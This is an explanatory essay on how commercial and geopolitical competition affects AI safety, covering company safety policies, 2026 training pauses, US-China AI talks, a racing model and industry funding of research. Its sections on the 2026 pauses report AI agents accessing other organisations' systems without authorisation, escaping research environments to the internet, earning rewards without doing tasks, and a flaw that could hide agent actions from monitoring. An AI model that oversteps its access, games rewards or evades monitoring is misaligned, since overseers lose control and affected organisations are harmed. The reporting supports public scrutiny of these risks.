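The clauses might even discourage developers from dropping safeguards. Shops that promise to match any competitor's price can deter price cuts, because a competitor that lowers its price will win few customers. Similarly, a developer may see less point in dropping a safeguard if it expects its rivals to drop theirs at once. But this deterrent works only if rivals would respond quickly, and OpenAI's conditions protect the public but would also slow its response.

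Companies can also keep a promise to test their models but give the testers less time. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to examine OpenAI's newest models, whereas one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

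OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, but the timing is weak evidence that competition with Google caused the short tests. The leading companies announce things so often that many launches will fall near a rival's by chance, and a company may pick such a date for publicity without having hurried the work. What staff told the reporters about the pressure they were under is better evidence, though unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a newspaper.

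OpenAI is partly right about automation, because a computer can run in a day tests that took people a month. But some tests still need time. In a post defending changes to its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described supporting a laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biological work. More powerful models are available before such studies finish.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

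Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

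Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. An appendix lists narrower commitments that depend on competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

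| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
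| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row shows what the other rows leave out and is not in the policy itself. The two promises to delay apply when Anthropic is far ahead or its rivals are careful too, which are the situations where economic models suggest a firm has the least to lose by being careful. Anthropic has promised nothing for the situation where the pressure to hurry is greatest. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still listed the appendix.

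Anthropic's main defence is that it faces a collective action problem. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

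Anthropic also expected the old requirements to become much harder to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that securing a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

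By Anthropic's account, the policy worked while the company could follow it at reasonable cost. In May 2025 the company acted alone in activating its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It rewrote the policy when it expected compliance to become more expensive.

Critics put more weight on competition. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking example because it had talked so much about safety (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He also blamed the companies for the race itself, saying they had stalled regulation that could have bound all of them. An Anthropic executive partly agreed with Tegmark's explanation, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors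 are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Competition is a more plausible cause of the change than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which was going on at the time. The employee who led the rewriting had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The company and its critics give nearly the same explanation, that competition led to the change, but they disagree about whether that is a good reason.

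How much one company's restraint reduces risk depends partly on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's caution may achieve little. But a company that stops training an agent that might break out of its computers removes that particular danger, whatever its rivals do. If three developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one loses control is 27.1%, and it falls to 19% if one developer stops. Anthropic's argument that a careless rival would cancel out its own restraint is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents with its own models, although its fear of losing influence applies to both.

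Anthropic replaced the old promise with rules that require more disclosure and may reveal a bad decision but don't forbid one. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It must get outside reviews of some risk reports. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

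The value of the old promise is debatable, since Anthropic could always rewrite the policy and had warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. Still, the promise was clear enough that the company could not abandon it quietly. OpenAI's superalignment pledge was vague, so people argued over whether the company had broken it.

### The pauses of 2026

In incidents that came to light from July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Both companies then held back some of their work.

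OpenAI first slowed the release of its Astra model, on 7 August, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "critical" skill at cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Astra had played no part in the July break-in that first raised the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

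OpenAI said it paused training because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks, and it wanted to take the time to meet them. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

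Outsiders offered other explanations for the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was legitimately trying to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that several senior safety staff had already left. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking for help in coordinating a slower pace, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. If pressure from employees did contribute, competition for scarce researchers can improve safety, because a company that ignores its researchers' worries may lose them to a rival.

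Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to look responsible. A contributor to the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggested that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing finances, but offered no evidence. It would have been an odd excuse, since a company that delays its best models would normally sell less.

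Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require one as long as Anthropic followed the safeguards it described. OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival was publicly declining to make, which suggests that developers do not simply copy one another's haste. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

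Anthropic had been holding back too. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, so the pause was probably under way when it published the 186-page report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. That may explain why Anthropic announced the pause, but it explains the pause itself less well, because a firm that wanted only publicity would probably not have kept quiet for most of the month.

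Anthropic's pause covered "higher-risk" training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and was narrower than some headlines implied. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of this training had resumed by the end of August, while some environments remained paused pending review or better monitoring software. The company had also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, but these had resumed too.

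OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and it resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

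METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

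### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a company giving up something it could have sold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects (etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026)). Analysts at Bloomberg Economics noted that it was better at difficult tasks but worse at staying within set limits. They argued that delay is especially expensive in a market where the lead changes quickly and customers can find comparable models elsewhere (etnet's *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026)).

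OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, at prices 20% below those of the original GPT-6 Astra (The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)). If GPT-6.1 had come out in October as planned, customers would have had an improved model about two and a half to seven weeks sooner. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to offer, which must have made the decision easier. Many customers would also have disliked an agent that exceeds its instructions, so safety served OpenAI's own interests more than it usually does.

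No company has published figures for the sales it lost. Some of the burden fell on staff. According to etnet, an OpenAI employee who works on agent security wrote that the preceding months had been "hell" for the safety teams and that he had missed his sister's wedding. A company that depends on a few exhausted specialists can't easily sustain that effort through repeated incidents.

From early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. The 150 engineers were about 2.8% of the company's September headcount, and probably a larger share in April because the company was growing fast. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

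### Did restraint come before harm?

The transfer of engineers was not a response to the July incidents, since it began almost four months earlier. Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. The motive was therefore partly commercial, though the public also has an interest in keeping such a model from criminals.

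Anthropic had held back some training before July as well. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only once they were fixed.

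That work was probably worth doing. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, the model broke out of a simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same tests. The company designed and ran this experiment itself, and the result favors its claim that its spring investment had prevented something worse. But it also admitted that some flawed environments had slipped through and may have contributed to the incidents, and that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, where those incidents happened.

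| What the company held back in 2026 | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three days of Mythos Preview training | Three days' work lost, February | Signs of cheating in training |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month, from April | Faulty environments and a strained review process |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, around August | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
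| OpenAI: training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced in August | Unauthorised access, and rapid progress in its research |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model gaining internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor released 17 November | Poor results in tests before release |

The companies showed some restraint before anyone outside them was hurt, but the broadest pauses in training came only after their agents had reached systems they should not have. Nolan reported that someone widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher complained about this on social media, asking the industry to slow down next time before "any absurd loss of control events".

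Competition may not be the whole reason for the delay. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe, so its leaders may have been willing to stop in June but seen no need to. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI found warning signs in testing and acted on them. But the quality of a company's testing is hard to separate from its willingness to stop, because a company in a hurry may not take the time needed to find out that it should.

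Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that others could predict and verify. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. Most of the measures they adopted in August detect agents that are already misbehaving. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, which would limit the damage but might not prevent it.

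## How does rivalry between states change public money and rules?

A law that bound every American developer would let each slow down without falling behind the others. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so the American government faces much the same choice as a company with a close rival. Governments that see AI as a contest between states have resisted rules that might slow their own developers, and have put money into capability and defence. They have also come to treat safety largely as a matter of national security.

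### Rules as a handicap

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and advises federal agencies to consider a US state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, so a state with strict rules could lose funding. That February, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

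This argument does not always persuade lawmakers. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to discourage states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Despite the competition with China, opponents wanted states to stay free to protect children and artists, among others.

China's record suggests that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to assess the security of those services and register them with the authorities. Chinese developers have still stayed within about a year of American ones. However, much of this regulation controls political content, and complying with it may take a developer less time than testing for catastrophic risks. China's record is therefore weak evidence of how much the rules that safety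 researchers want would slow a country down.

### Money for capability and defence

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together they could reach $800 million, more than 70 times the annual budget of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The Pentagon also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, though much of that was for drones and other hardware. In early 2025 China set up a state-backed fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) for its AI industry.

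None of this proves that rivalry took money away from safety. Armed forces spend heavily on most new technologies, and the administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. But defence spending makes the military an important customer, with its own views on which limits a developer should set.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy in which he judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, Axios reported. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left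 broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

The Pentagon could have bought from another company. The label went further because it can also discourage other military contractors from using a company's products. American officials normally reserve such measures for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days of the dispute, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. The refusal may have helped Anthropic's reputation more than it helped the people it was meant to protect, since another supplier was ready to take Anthropic's place.

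### When safety becomes security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and gave it a new team on criminal misuse and closer links with defence scientists. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

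A few months later, CAISI published tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre made this comparison while under instructions to defend American companies' interests, which gives outsiders more reason to want the tests repeated, though the results may well be accurate.

Both governments still supported work on preventing accidents and loss of control. The British institute launched its Alignment Project after it changed its name. The White House's plan recommended research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, partly because armed forces cannot make full use of unpredictable systems. Governments therefore have a reason to fund safety work that makes military systems more reliable, much as companies have a reason to fund safety work that helps sell their products.

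AI ethics fared worse. The plan called for removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the voluntary AI risk guidance that NIST, CAISI's parent body, publishes. Domestic politics explains this change better than rivalry with China does, because deleting those subjects from voluntary guidance would hardly speed up research. But once officials define safety as protection against foreign enemies, criminals and terrorists, biased loan decisions no longer seem to count as a safety problem.

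| Kind of care | Effect of treating safety as national security | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Gains | The danger is one that security agencies already work on |
| Protection of models against theft | Gains | A stolen model helps the rival directly |
| Research on control and alignment | Usually gains | Armed forces want systems that follow orders |
| Human control of weapons | Mixed | Commanders want control but fear being slower than the enemy |
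| Privacy | Often loses | The state may want the data itself |
| Work on bias and fairness | Loses | The people harmed are rarely a security concern |
| AI welfare | No clear place | Treating AI systems well gives a state no obvious advantage |

Even the work that gains may become harder to check, because governments often keep research on weapons secret.

### Why each side may think its own victory is safer

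Some people who worry about AI want their country to build it as fast as possible. They argue that if a powerful system will be built anyway, the more careful country should build it first. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The argument has some force, because a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on safety, and some governments may be more careful than others.

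*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model that David Tan first published in December 2025, shows how this goes wrong when both sides believe it. In the model, two states can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. If the system is aligned, which has probability π, that state receives its value V. If it is not aligned, both states suffer a loss D. The second state gains nothing in either case.

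To put invented numbers on this, let the cost be 10, the value 50, the loss from a disaster 200, and the chance of alignment 80%. The state that goes first can expect

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10,

and the state that comes second can expect

−0.2 × 200 = −40.

Both would be better off if neither deployed the system, which would leave them at 0. But each state expects its rival to deploy if it waits, so it compares −10 with −40 and deploys first. The expected loss from disaster is 40 either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

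Going first therefore beats coming second once V exceeds I/π, or 12.5, however terrible the disaster would be. Going first makes a gain on average only once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π = (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5.

Between 12.5 and 62.5, both states are willing to deploy at an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 200, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which both states would deploy at an expected loss, without making either more cautious.

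Now suppose a state thinks its rival is less careful, and that the rival's system would have only a 60% chance of being aligned. Coming second is then worth −80, so the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 70. The extra 40 is what Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance of alignment) = 200 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 40.

This state would deploy first even if its own system had no economic value, since it would expect −50 from deploying such a system and −80 from letting its rival deploy. The premium also grows with D, so the states that fear a disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. If the rival also believes its own system is safer, both hurry, although at most one of them can be right.

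Hurrying can also destroy the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment is 1 − e^−λτ, where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance is 78% after three years but only 63% after two. A state that deployed after two years instead of three, to forestall a rival with a 70% chance of alignment, would therefore be less likely than the rival to have an aligned system.

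These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Without that assumption, waiting might leave both states at 0, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a state that holds back can expect to survive because the threat of retaliation restrains its enemy. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

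Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He reasons that the attacker could never test a plan to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, and that the rival could hide the weapons, build decoys or find other ways to deliver them.

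If Fearon is right, coming second would be less catastrophic than Tan supposes, but it would have to be much less so to change the states' decisions. In the example above, they would stop deploying at an expected loss only if the state that came second still received about 44% of the system's value.

### Is there a race to win?

The United States and China clearly compete in AI. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces wanted AI in order to act faster than their adversaries. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

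It is much less clear that both countries are competing in a winner-takes-all race. China's State Council focused its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country can meet such a target without being the first to invent anything. But DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies openly aim for AGI, and published policy would not reveal a secret government programme to build it.

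The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, China's president, has said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He may be sincere, but China is short of advanced chips, so it also has an interest in persuading other countries to share.

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous whether or not a race existed. It could make governments more suspicious of each other, hinder cooperation and give people an excuse to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, and that American claims about one could help bring it about.

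Chips show how that might happen. American officials restrict sales because they believe China is racing. Chinese leaders see the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, so they fund a domestic chip industry, which American officials can then cite as proof of the race. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry well before 2022, so American restrictions probably strengthened an existing policy. Nobody can observe what Chinese leaders would have done if American officials had never spoken of a race.

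Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state might attack a rival's AI facilities because it wrongly feared the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Sarah Kreps thinks that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is already leading developers to cut corners on safety and security.

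Kreps is probably right that uncertainty is dangerous, but the benefit she describes comes mostly from transparency. States racing each other have more reason to hide what they are doing, so a faster race could easily reduce transparency.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

Rivals can still have a common interest in avoiding disaster. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. They began a new dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House called the talks the "Super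 Intelligence" dialogue.

The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would currently convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Neither government would have to give up any AI capabilities to use the channel.

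But the channel will work only if governments learn of incidents in the first place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its leading companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 made similar points in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed questions for the next round of talks, including which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and how to define major risks jointly. It also wanted consequences for failing to report.

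Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

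An army that needs a person to approve each strike may be slower than an enemy whose machines decide for themselves, so it is hard to accept Bessent's claim that the new understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Bob Work expected that the United States would not hand such decisions to machines unless its rival did. If China takes the same position, the two are in something like a stag hunt, where each will keep humans in charge as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so there is little basis for that trust.

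Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely, The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that cooperation was harder because China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Both views fit the economic models, in which a competitor can be more cautious when it has a comfortable lead.

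The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected it to cover good practices for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both required the same tests, neither could object that the tests put it at a disadvantage.

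But they disagree on who should write such rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

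## How do employers and funders shape which research is done?

Companies, governments and donors can change what researchers study without giving any orders. For example, a doctoral student might want to find out whether an AI hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly. A rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a paper that needs only a computer can cost less than $1,000, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). The tool's maker can also refuse her access to it. If she works for the maker, its managers may decide whether she can publish. If she hopes to become a professor, hiring committees will count her papers and grants, which favours quick, cheap projects. She may well choose another question as a result.

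Funders could offset this by paying more for research with people. But *Studying People to Study AI* notes that programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and Britain's Alignment Project have mainly supported technical safety.

### Who employs AI researchers?

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies increasingly dominate the main inputs to AI research, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. They reported that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

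The gap has probably not closed since. Stanford HAI credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, though universities still produced the most highly cited research. University researchers can study a company's model without building their own, but the company decides how much of it they can see. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

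Companies seem to influence research more by employing people than by giving grants. Ahmed and colleagues found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and found company funding in only 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. These funding figures are minimums, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders.

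Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. That may be partly because companies choose researchers who were already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, though they report that it cites other company-funded work only about 2% more often than work with other kinds of funding.

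Pay is only part of what draws people to companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 64% at Meta. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's biggest offers and credited the company's mission for keeping staff. If he is right, a company known for safety can attract researchers who care about it, but those researchers then rely on a company competing to develop AI for their salaries, computing power and permission to publish.

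### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council funded a great deal of respectable science. Much of this research concerned the basic biology of cancer, and the industry benefited without needing to falsify anything because the work drew scientists away from studying the effects of smoking.

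One study examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to find out how common technology company funding was. It counted anyone who had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large companies. It classed professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it since 2015.

| Professors at the four universities | Company money | None listed | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible share of all |
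|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column shows what the share would be if none, or all, of the professors whose funding is unknown had received company money. If past jobs, internships and support during their studies are also counted, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories had some financial tie to the companies. This 97% is the study's most quoted result, but a student internship counts as much towards it as a large research grant.

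AI ethics professors were no more likely to have received company grants than AI professors in general. That is weak evidence against the idea that companies were singling out potential critics, though it would be just as worrying if the whole field depended on company money. The study does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academics. They also warn that the four elite universities they studied may not be representative of others.

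Funders can also shape a field by choosing which questions are studied, even when they don't influence the findings. Sam Altman gave $14 million towards a $60 million study that paid about a thousand lower-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The researchers reported that cash alone did not solve problems such as chronic illness, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Nothing suggests that Altman influenced the result. But he funded research on how to support people if AI takes their jobs, not on whether companies should automate those jobs.

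Some scholars defend company funding. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research in which academics with industry funding published more and said the funding let them study newer and more interesting topics. A professor may also be unable to study a company's systems without access to them.

Disclosure helps readers judge such work, but authors control what they disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a prominent policy article for not mentioning the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 20% of papers showed some link to industry, and that these papers had about twice the impact of independent work.

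*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes that universities weaken the incentive to seek industry grants by no longer counting them as a sign of good performance and, in effect, taxing them heavily. Professors could still take the money but would no longer need it for promotion.

### Ethics staff who cannot stop a launch

Researchers inside companies have access that academics lack, but often little authority. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people responsible for ethics at large technology companies. One executive worried that following rules that rivals ignored would put his company at a disadvantage. Another interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". Several thought a company would take up ethics only once it was confident of surviving.

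Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. Their coworkers were usually friendly and agreed that the work mattered, but the ethics workers could generally only advise. Product managers controlled the money and the timetable, and they often consulted the ethics team only after engineers had trained the model. By then, any serious change threatened the launch date, which leaders had set partly to beat investors' expectations.

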